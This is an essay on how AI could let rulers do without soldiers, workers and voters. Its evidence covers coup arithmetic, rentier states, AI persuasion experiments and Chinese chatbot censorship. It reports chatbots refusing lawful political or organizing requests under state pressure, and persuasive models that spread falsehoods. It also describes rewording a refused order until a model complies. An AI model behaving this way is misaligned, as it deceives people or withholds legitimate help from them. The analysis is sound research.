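When one person's refusal prompts others to refuse, a plot is more likely to meet no refusals at all and also more likely to collapse. This is why plotters try so hard to make success look inevitable. Copies of one AI model are the extreme case because they would all obey or all refuse, so twenty robots running the same software provide little more protection against a plot than one. A single flaw in the model could compromise every unit at once, although a single sound refusal could also stop them all.

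The comparison also depends on how many units have to obey. If the plotter needs only 16 of the 20, and the rest stand aside, enough independent human units will obey about 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the machine. AI's large advantage in the first calculation comes from assuming that any one unit can stop the plot. That assumption is more realistic if the units that refuse also fight back, as some did in the failed coups that De Bruin studied.

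A leader may also be able to reword an order that a machine has refused and try again. Suppose an AI system refuses nine out of ten versions of an unlawful order. If the leader tries 20 versions and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 88%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse similar ones. A colonel who hears an unlawful order, by contrast, remembers it, may warn others, and can testify about it later. A machine would do that only if somebody had designed it to keep a record that the leader couldn't erase.

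### Whom the ruler would still need

A machine army still needs people to repair it, supply its parts, update its software and write its instructions. Suppose the order in the example needs the AI and three such specialists to cooperate, and each does so independently with a probability of 0.9. The order would then succeed about 66% of the time, compared with 12% when it needs 20 human units. The check would be weaker but would remain, and the specialists would hold the power that commanders hold now. Disputes between AI companies and armed forces over permitted uses show that suppliers can already object.

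Automation in one office may also achieve little if the next office doesn't act. Bullock and colleagues describe a system that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

Forethought responds that AI could eventually do the maintenance and manufacturing too, but this would require robots that don't yet exist at scale. It cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it accepts that matching people at every task needs significant technical progress. Even inexpensive robots couldn't replace army mechanics unless they could repair damaged vehicles in places like muddy fields. Leaders could therefore have an army that needs fewer people long before they could do without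 other people entirely.

AI systems might also refuse unlawful orders. Forethought expects pressure on developers to make systems follow the law, particularly in the armed forces. Some developers already intend this. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares the models to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past power grabs needed, and says the models should refuse as those people could. But a stated intention doesn't show how a model would behave under pressure. Forethought also notes that militaries have so far designed their AI systems to follow instructions and left legal judgement to the human operators.

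Recognizing an unlawful order can be difficult even for a well-designed system. South Korea's constitution allows the president to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that Yoon had acted illegally, but soldiers had to decide that night whether to obey. In Berlin in 1920, officials had to work out which of two governments was legitimate. A system that refused every order of unclear legality would be useless to an army, but one that followed them all would greatly help someone planning a coup.

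### How far automation has gone

Official documents from 2023 to early 2026 mostly describe AI that assists soldiers and officials. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but most need approval from senior officials. In December 2025 the department made a commercial chatbot available to about three million staff. Its AI strategy of January 2026 goes further. Under it, AI agents would support decisions from campaign planning to carrying out strikes.

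Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposes an army whose equipment mix is 20% crewed, 40% reusable and uncrewed, and 40% single-use weapons such as shells and attack drones. Uncrewed equipment can still have a human operator, so such an army could need fewer soldiers at the front without giving up human control. Governments publish much less about how many of their weapons can already attack without a person's approval.

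Civil services have adopted AI quickly, but mainly as a tool for their staff. The US government's 2023 inventory listed over 1,000 uses. Bullock and colleagues found that most of these produced or simplified data, supported decisions or made predictions, and they found no agents able to carry out varied and complex tasks on their own. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, almost double their 2023 total. Generative AI uses at those agencies rose from 32 to 282. In a British government trial with 20,000 civil servants, an AI assistant saved them an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimate, which is a small part of the working day.

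A leader can also remove officials without having machines to replace them. More than 300,000 people left the US federal civil service in 2025, mostly by resigning or retiring, according to the government's personnel office. By contrast, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in September 2025 and assigned it to oversee public contracts. People at a state agency built the system, and the decree made the prime minister responsible for it.

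The American and British defence plans justify automation by the need to keep up with foreign rivals. They don't mention disobedient soldiers, but that omission is weak evidence about motive. Where a government first deploys autonomous units would be better evidence. A government afraid of its own officers would probably start with the palace guard and the garrison in the capital, rather than at the border, where the units would be most useful against foreign armies.

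## Replacing workers as the source of income

A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with machines would still have to pay for the machines. Most governments raise their money by taxing people's work, and most companies earn theirs by selling what their staff produce. Rulers and owners therefore have a reason to keep people healthy, skilled and willing to work, whether or not they care about them. If AI earned the money instead, that reason would weaken.

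### The stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson used a story about bandits to explain why a ruler who lives off people's output gains from keeping them productive. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next gang will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps rivals out does better by taking a regular share. If he takes too much, people plant less and he has less to take next year. He also gains from protecting them against other thieves and from paying for things that make them more productive.

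Suppose a stationary bandit takes 40% of everything people produce, and a school costs 100 coins. If educated workers produce an extra 300 coins, his share is 120 and he builds the school. If they produce only 200 more, his share is 80 and he doesn't build it, although the country would gain. He pays for something only if it adds at least 2.5 coins of output for every coin it costs. Now suppose AI does most of the skilled work, so the school adds only 50 coins. The bandit then invests in power stations and data centres instead of schools.

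*Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) sets out a model that can be used to calculate how far a self-interested elite would limit what it takes from workers. The elite owns the capital and also takes a share of workers' wages. Workers respond by working less or leaving the formal economy, so beyond a certain point the elite's income falls. The best share for the elite is φ/(1 + φ), where a higher φ means that effort responds less to pay. If φ is 1, the best share is half of all wages.

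The limit matters much less when wages are a small part of the economy. If wages make up 60% of it, roughly the American share, an elite that takes 90% of them instead of half loses about a third of its income. If they make up 5%, it loses about 2%. These losses come from putting illustrative numbers into the model. The elite would still earn slightly more by taking only half, but almost any political advantage from keeping workers poor would outweigh a 2% loss.

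### Why being needed can bring rights

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces political rights partly to this kind of dependence. Following Charles Tilly, it argues that states needed taxes, workers and soldiers, and became more responsive to the people who supplied them. Britain, for example, conscripted millions of men in the First World War, and in 1918 it extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. Other causes included the decades-old campaign for wider suffrage and the Russian Revolution, which had frightened governments across Europe.

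An elite might give workers votes instead of money because money is easy to take back. Workers can organize a general strike or an uprising only now and then. If the elite offers higher pay to end the unrest, workers know it can cut their pay again once the unrest is over. With the vote, they can defend their gains in quiet years too. Acemoglu uses this reasoning to explain why some elites gave up power peacefully.

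But rulers who need workers can also coerce them. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many black farmers in what is now South Africa were prospering. White-owned farms and mines needed cheap labour, so the colonists took land from these farmers and left them too poor to refuse low wages. According to Acemoglu, poor European settlers in North America did better, partly because they could move away to open land and partly because colonial rulers were less willing to treat Europeans so brutally. Workers seem to gain rights from being needed only when they can leave or refuse to work.

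### What a strike would cost

Suppose a government gets 100 of its 120 coins of revenue from labour. A strike that halves labour income costs it 50 coins, or 42% of its revenue. Later, AI brings in 190 coins and labour only 10. The same strike now costs 5 coins out of 200, or 2.5%. If the strikers want pensions that would cost 20 coins, the government would have saved money by giving in before the change, but now it saves money by waiting out the strike.

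The US government is still close to the first case. Individual income and payroll taxes made up more than 80% of federal revenue in 2024, although part of the income tax falls on investment income.

A government could end up in the second case without choosing to. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, cite a formula for the most a government can collect in labour taxes, as a share of output: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, but only about 5% when they receive 5%. The government would then need another source of revenue, and AI profits would be the obvious one.

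The strike example assumes that AI income continues while people are on strike. If the strikers include the people who run power stations and data centres, and they can also stop a quarter of AI income, the loss rises from 2.5% to about 26%. Iran's oil workers had this kind of leverage in late 1978, when their strikes cut the country's oil output by more than two thirds and helped bring down the Shah. Automation could therefore leave a few thousand technicians with more power over a government than millions of other workers, at least until machines can do the technicians' jobs too.

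### From lost leverage to lost rights

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence gradually, without anybody planning it, as companies and states automate to keep up with their rivals. A state funded by AI profits has less reason to invest in people's skills and loses less by restricting their rights. Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If most people lived on payments from the state, they would lose the leverage they have had as taxpayers, and the state would gain economic leverage over them.

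Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of countries that are rich in oil or minerals but badly governed. They focus on the incentives of powerful actors, arguing that once AI can do people's jobs, governments and companies will get a better return from investing in data centres than in education and training. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first hiring fewer juniors and then replacing more senior staff. If so, young workers would be the first that owners stop depending on.

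In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that elites accepted public education, health care and pensions because they needed productive workers and feared revolution. If AI and robots removed both reasons, elites would have an incentive to undo these reforms and none to fund a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). He presents this as an unlikely worst case.

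In this worst case, the elite could also cut itself off from everyone else. A feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and many others, so he lived among people he had obligations to. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow its food and clean its house. The family would buy and sell very little, so the government would have little to tax.

The weak point in this argument is the step from having no reason to pay for public services to having a reason to abolish them. Saving money is one possible reason, but it matters less if AI makes the country much richer. A school system that costs 20 coins takes a sixth of a revenue of 120 coins but only 1% of 2,000, so even slight goodwill could keep it open. Carvalho doubts that goodwill would last among elites who lived apart from everyone else. He also thinks output could shrink, partly because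 people who can't compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills.

Fear is another possible reason, but it can also lead an elite to spend more on schools. Agustina Paglayan (2022) found in *Education or Indoctrination?* that governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience. A ruler who no longer needed skilled workers but still feared a revolt might keep the schools and change what they teach.

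### Whether owners need customers

A common reply to these arguments is that companies can't make a profit if nobody can afford their products. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, examines this with a model that makes four main assumptions:

- People buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, taking one of each until their money runs out.
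- A few oligarchs hold political power. Each owns the modern method of making one good, which is cheaper per unit but needs a fixed amount of skilled work.
- AI replaces all the skilled workers. Only the oligarchs can use it, so no newcomer can undercut them.
- Everyone can still earn a basic wage from unskilled work.

Each oligarch saves money by using AI. But when all of them use it, the skilled middle class disappears, and luxury makers lose their customers.

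Suppose each worker then earns 100 coins, and every good sells for 10 coins and costs 5 to make. Each worker can afford ten goods. Their makers each earn a profit of 5 coins per worker, or 50 in total, while the makers of the eleventh and twelfth goods sell nothing. Those two would like the government to take a third of all profits to fund a basic income. This would give each worker another 20 coins, enough to buy all twelve goods. But each maker would then keep only about 3.3 coins per worker, and total profits per worker would fall to 40. The first ten makers would together lose about 16.7 coins per worker, and the other two would together gain about 6.7.

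The outcome depends on how the oligarchs settle their differences. If one maker of luxuries can decide for everyone, he chooses AI and a basic income just large enough for people to afford his product. If the state can't collect enough tax to pay for that income, he may prefer to block AI so that skilled workers keep their jobs and keep spending. Saint-Paul calls blocking AI for this reason post-Fordism, after Henry Ford's high wages.

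If the oligarchs compete by paying politicians, the makers of necessities outbid everyone else and get AI with no redistribution. These producers would pay to block AI only if they expected it to bring high taxes, for instance because of popular pressure. In an extended version of the model, oligarchs also value staying in business for its own sake. If they value it enough, those who would lose their firms can pay enough to keep AI out.

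Each owner needs customers, but owners as a group can't get richer by giving people money to spend on their products. In the example, the 20 coins of basic income come back as 20 coins of sales, but the extra goods cost 10 coins to make. The problem would be worse if AI did the unskilled work too, because people would have no wages, and a tax on the profits from selling to them could never raise enough to pay for what they bought.

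The results depend heavily on the assumption that only the oligarchs can use AI. If anyone could use it, competition would push the price down to 5 coins, and the same wages would buy twenty goods without any basic income. The model also leaves out elections and revolts, and its oligarchs care about profits and their firms' survival, so it doesn't show what they would do if they feared losing power.

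### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from an asset such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. These states are the closest thing to a real test of what happens when a government stops depending on its citizens for money.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending may reduce the demand for accountability, and that oil money can pay for security forces. Oil wealth may also fail to move people into the skilled jobs that make organizing easier.

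Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Comparing countries can mislead, because some oil states might have been autocracies without oil. The monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, for instance, didn't become undemocratic because of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic.

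Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in who received the money. Foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalized their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross found that from then on, oil did make autocracies less likely to become democracies. If they are right, a valuable asset protects a ruler only when he controls the income from it. Most AI income now goes to companies, so a government would become a rentier through AI only if it taxed those companies heavily or owned them.

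Rentier rulers don't necessarily neglect their citizens. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that provide free schooling and health care to their citizens, and Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most people there live in abject poverty. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Fear of revolt evidently gave him a reason to spend on people whose taxes he didn't need. AI surveillance and policing could weaken that reason as well.

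The foreign workers who do much of the private-sector work in the Gulf may be a better warning. These economies need them, but employers can easily replace them, governments can send them home, and they have far fewer rights than citizens.

Norway is the best-known case of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. When companies discovered a large oil field off its coast in 1969, the country had long had free elections, independent courts, strong unions and a capable civil service. Voters, judges, unions and civil servants could therefore influence how the money was spent before any leader could use it to rule without them. The government saves its oil income in a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, so it still relies heavily on ordinary taxes.

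In Venezuela, by contrast, the oil industry developed under a dictatorship in the 1920s, and lasting democracy began only in 1958. From 1999, Hugo Chávez used oil money to build support while he weakened the courts and other checks on his power.

Acemoglu's general explanation for why the order matters is that the people who hold power when new wealth arrives have the most say in who gets it, and the wealth then adds to their power. Small initial differences between countries can therefore become large ones.

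Norway's example is less reassuring for AI than for oil, because oil did not replace Norwegian workers. Most Norwegians still work, pay tax and can strike, which helps protect the institutions that existed before the oil. Advanced AI could generate income and replace workers at the same time, leaving elections and courts without much of that protection.

### Choosing a technology for who gains from it

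Owners may also prefer a technology that produces less in total if it gives them more. Acemoglu models this choice with a frontier, a curve showing the combinations of income for rich and poor that a society can reach by changing its policies or technology. More automation moves income towards the rich, who own most of the capital. In his model, the rich always want production to rely more on capital than the poor would like. A society can therefore automate too much, giving machines tasks that people would do more productively.

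For example, suppose one technology produces 120 coins, of which owners receive 50 and workers 70. Another produces only 110, but owners receive 70 and workers 40. Both sides would be better off if the owners used the first technology and workers paid them 25 coins, which would leave owners with 75 and workers with 45. But if owners have no way to collect such a payment, they choose the second technology.

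Like rulers who adopt technology selectively, owners may also choose a technology for the control it gives them. The historian David Noble described a possible case in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools. One recorded the movements of a skilled machinist and played them back, while the other followed instructions that engineers had written. Noble argued that managers preferred the second partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. But there were also sound engineering reasons to prefer it, since it could cut complex aircraft parts that a machinist would have struggled to demonstrate.

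If a company chose less productive AI to weaken its workers, that sacrifice would suggest fear rather than a simple desire for profit. However, excessive automation can have other causes. Irwin and colleagues point out that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital, which encourages companies to replace people even when the machines are no better. Acemoglu also emphasizes the role of ideas, since researchers and executives who believe AI should imitate and replace people will build that kind of AI even if none of them fear workers.

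### Voters and workers in 2026

People who lose their jobs to AI would keep their votes. Pensioners have political influence even though they can't withhold their labor. Carvalho himself treats ending Social Security, the main American public pension, as politically unthinkable. If most people depended on payments from AI income, a party that promised to cut those payments would struggle to win an election.

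The value of the vote depends on whether those in power respect the result. Acemoglu distinguishes the power that laws give people from the power they have because they can organize, spend money or cause disruption. Pensioners live among working people who can strike and protest, and who expect to draw pensions themselves. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have the same legal right to vote, but much less power to defend it if a government cancelled an election. Voters would therefore have more power to decide who owns and taxes AI before it replaced most workers than afterwards.

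In 2026 there was little sign that AI had replaced workers on that scale. In August, the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement. But they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. An earlier version of their study, which Irwin and colleagues cite, found no similar change for experienced workers.

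The gap among young workers is what Drago and Laine's argument about junior jobs would predict, but it could have other causes, such as companies hiring too many people after the pandemic and then cutting back on recruitment. Employment figures also may not show a loss of leverage, because people can keep their jobs while their share of the country's income falls. The share of government revenue that comes from wages would more directly measure how much a government still depends on its workers.

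## Shaping what people believe

A ruler who no longer needed people's work might still need their votes, or at least need them not to revolt. He could try to secure either by changing what they believe, and AI offers three ways to do so. He can use it to persuade people directly, as when a party's chatbot argues with voters. He can control what widely used systems say, for example by making companies' chatbots decline questions about a protest. Or he can fill the web with favourable material, which developers then use to train their models. Direct persuasion requires people's attention, and controlling what chatbots say requires power over the companies that run them. Publishing material requires neither, so it can also influence chatbots made abroad.

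### Why a ruler might want a divided public

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, uses a mathematical model to work out what public opinion a ruling elite would choose if it could pay to change it. Each period runs as follows:

1. The elite learns which of two policies it wants. It may want the other one next period.
2. It can pay to change the share of the public that supports each policy. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.
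3. The policy with majority support takes effect. If the public is evenly split, the elite chooses.
4. The elite gains a fixed amount if it gets the policy it wanted, and public opinion carries over to the next period.

In an invented example, getting the policy it wants is worth 10 coins a year to the elite. Moving opinion by 10 percentage points costs 2.5 coins, and moving it by 40 points costs 40. The elite looks two years ahead, counts both years equally, and has an even chance of changing its mind next year. If 90% of people support the policy it wants now, it leaves opinion alone, because reversing such a large majority would never be worth the cost.

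Now suppose AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a tenth. Reversing the majority would cost only 4 coins, or less if done in two steps. The elite's best option is to spend about 0.4 coins this year to lower support to 77%, even though it currently agrees with the policy, and another 1.8 coins next year if it changes its mind.

Kunievsky calls this a polarization pull. An evenly split public is the cheapest to move in either direction, so an elite unsure of what it will want later never moves opinion away from an even split. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion towards that split faster. Polarization here means how evenly people divide, not how much the two sides dislike each other.

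Competition between elites can make the public more united or more divided, depending on the cost of persuasion. Suppose two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, persuasion costs what it did at first, and 60% of people support the policy the current elite wants. Without a rival, the elite would lower support to about 57%. But the rival would pay up to 10 coins to reverse the majority, which is enough to move opinion by 20 points. So the current elite does better to spend 2.5 coins raising support to 70%, where the rival will not try to reverse it. If persuasion cost half as much, the elite would have to raise support to 78%. At a tenth of the original cost, this defence would fail because the rival could afford to reverse even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's longer simulations, opinion then moves towards an even split.

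These results are theoretical, and Kunievsky doesn't test whether any elite behaves this way. The model also doesn't represent fear of losing office, because the single elite always stays in power and the two rivals alternate on a fixed schedule whatever people think of them. An incumbent who could use persuasion to win elections would have a further reason, absent from the model, to build lasting support. Kunievsky doesn't specify the elite's motives, so the same reasoning would apply to a well-meaning government that expected its view of the public interest to change.

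### How persuasive AI is

The strongest evidence on direct persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

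The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The best-performing experts could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in agreement, in points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
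| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it lost its advantage and only tied with them. Its usual messages were nearly 300 words long, compared with the debaters' 54, and it usually made about three times as many checkable claims per conversation as it did under these limits.

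The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was giving them false information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar problem in experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual, and both made the models less accurate. A government willing to spread falsehoods might therefore get a persuasive system without having the most advanced one.

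In the fourth experiment of 2026, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The conversations therefore affected behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote or joining a protest.

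Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The remaining 1.9 points are notable after a single short conversation, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of regular conversations would add up.

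### China's rules for chatbots

A government can also influence opinion by deciding what other people's chatbots may say, and China has gone furthest in writing this into law. Its 2023 measures on generative AI set out to encourage innovation, but Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the registration in 2024.

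The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces these rules through companies. Its inspectors have checked how chatbots respond to politically sensitive questions, and during a 2025 campaign it reported that companies had become better at blocking such content. Companies that break the rules can face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

Newer rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, published them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules took effect on 15 July. They require safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and elderly people. They also restrict content. A draft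 described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) would have barred companies from producing material that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, along with obscenity, gambling and violence.

The regulator's stated aims include promoting the industry's healthy development and safeguarding national security, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The rules are a form of selective adoption, but many of the provisions have nothing to do with the Communist Party's survival, and a democratic government might also want to stop companion apps from exploiting lonely teenagers. The wording of Article 17 is better evidence of political concern, because it singles out services for their capacity to mobilize people, which a government worried only about fraud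 or children's safety would have little reason to do.

### What chatbots refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models behave as the rules suggest they would. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

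Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false, and users may not have realized that anything was missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned democracy campaigner who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the other models.

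Learning from a censored internet doesn't seem to fully explain why Chinese models behave like this, because they should then do much better in English. They refused only somewhat less in English, and the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models are not just more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. But its academic origins could also explain this, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals. The models are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025.

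Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined which political requests newer models refuse. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and varied whether it took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organize other people, and whether the activity supported or opposed the government.

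The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the same request when it concerned China. Whether the user wanted to organize people also mattered more than which side they were on. The models refused requests to mobilize people more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could help people act together. Fear of organized crowds could explain why someone would block a rally in his own favour, which dislike of criticism alone would not.

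These refusals don't fully match what a ruler would want, because companies decide how to apply the rules. The Chinese models also refused some critical requests that involved no organizing, even though rulers can learn from complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies block too much because they risk punishment for what they let through.

Liu and colleagues found weaker evidence for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially reluctant to answer political requests of every kind. They compared how often models refused harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and harmful requests unrelated to politics. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But they tested only four models from each country, and almost a quarter of the possible ways to divide those eight into two groups would have produced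 a difference at least this large. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

A low overall refusal rate can also hide selective censorship. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports tests on material from Wikipedia in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, while DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. But the topics DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China and the political persecution of intellectuals.

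Western companies' chatbots have avoided political subjects too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites an audit in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. It also cites a study in which Google's Gemini refused 79% of the time during the 2024 European elections. A company may want to avoid spreading false information about an election or getting into trouble with a government, but these figures don't show why the chatbots refused.

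Political slant in the answers that chatbots do give is harder to measure. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from Arabic-speaking countries, China, Russia and the West, and also among American models. However, results can change with the test or the language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five models' scores on one political questionnaire shifted between English, Spanish and French enough to change how the models compared with each other. A small difference in slant is therefore poor evidence that a government or an owner intervened.

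### State media in the training data

A government can also influence chatbots that it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training AI, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

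The researchers then further trained a small open model on different sets of Chinese documents. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

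Developers don't disclose exactly what they use to train commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested the models indirectly. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, and had assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Across 37 other countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models answering in that language were more favourable to the government where there was less press freedom. This is a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may view its government more favourably for other reasons.

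Languages with little online text may be the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compiles 118 million state media articles and reports that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China's government closely controls.

Developers can counteract this influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. Developers also adjust a model's behaviour after training it on web text, and *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research that traces much of the geopolitical bias in models to this later stage. If that is right, the company that trains a model has more influence over its political bias than the governments whose articles are in the training data.

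The state articles were written for human readers, and Waight and colleagues think their effect on AI has so far been unintentional. But a government that learns of this effect has a new reason to keep its media free to read online, especially while independent newspapers charge for access or block AI companies.

### From changing minds to staying in power

The experiments show that AI can change some people's opinions on policy in a short conversation, but not that a government could use it to control what a whole population believes, or that doing so would keep a leader in office.

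A chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it. The participants were paid to do so, but most citizens won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a government chatbot. If 5% of adults had one such conversation and responded like the participants, average agreement across the country would rise by about 0.6 points at first, of which 0.1 would remain several months later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but much smaller than the tenfold fall in the earlier example. The cost could drop further if the persuasion came from an assistant or companion that people already talked to regularly, because nobody would have to pay to reach them.

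In the experiments, each conversation presented one side. Voters in a contested election hear from several, and since opponents can also use AI, the effects may partly cancel out. That depends on everyone having access to similar systems. A government that controls the country's chatbots can make them help its supporters and refuse its opponents, and a company that favoured one party could do the same.

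Learning to distrust arguments from machines may protect people less than one might hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. People may be warier of a chatbot they know the government controls, but the evidence on labels doesn't cover that case.

Users who distrust a chatbot can switch to another if one is available. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so people there have to get around the block to use it. Users also have to notice that something is wrong before they switch. Pan and Xu point out that people who ask sensitive questions to test a chatbot often know the answer already, while those who rely on it for basic facts are the least likely to notice an omission.

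A ruler may not need to change anyone's opinion to stay in power. Many people can dislike him and still stay at home because they don't know how many others would join a protest. If chatbots won't help them write a petition or find out about a demonstration elsewhere, organizing becomes a little harder. To find out whether this protects incumbents, researchers would have to compare protests or votes in places where people began using restricted chatbots at different times. Refusal rates and opinion surveys can't answer that question.

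## Companies and states: who decides what the AI does

A ruler who uses AI for policing, war, income or persuasion depends on whoever can change the AI, withhold it or switch it off. In the United States, that mostly means a few companies. In China, companies also build the models, but the state can overrule them much more easily. In either country, someone who controls one part of an AI system may not control the rest.

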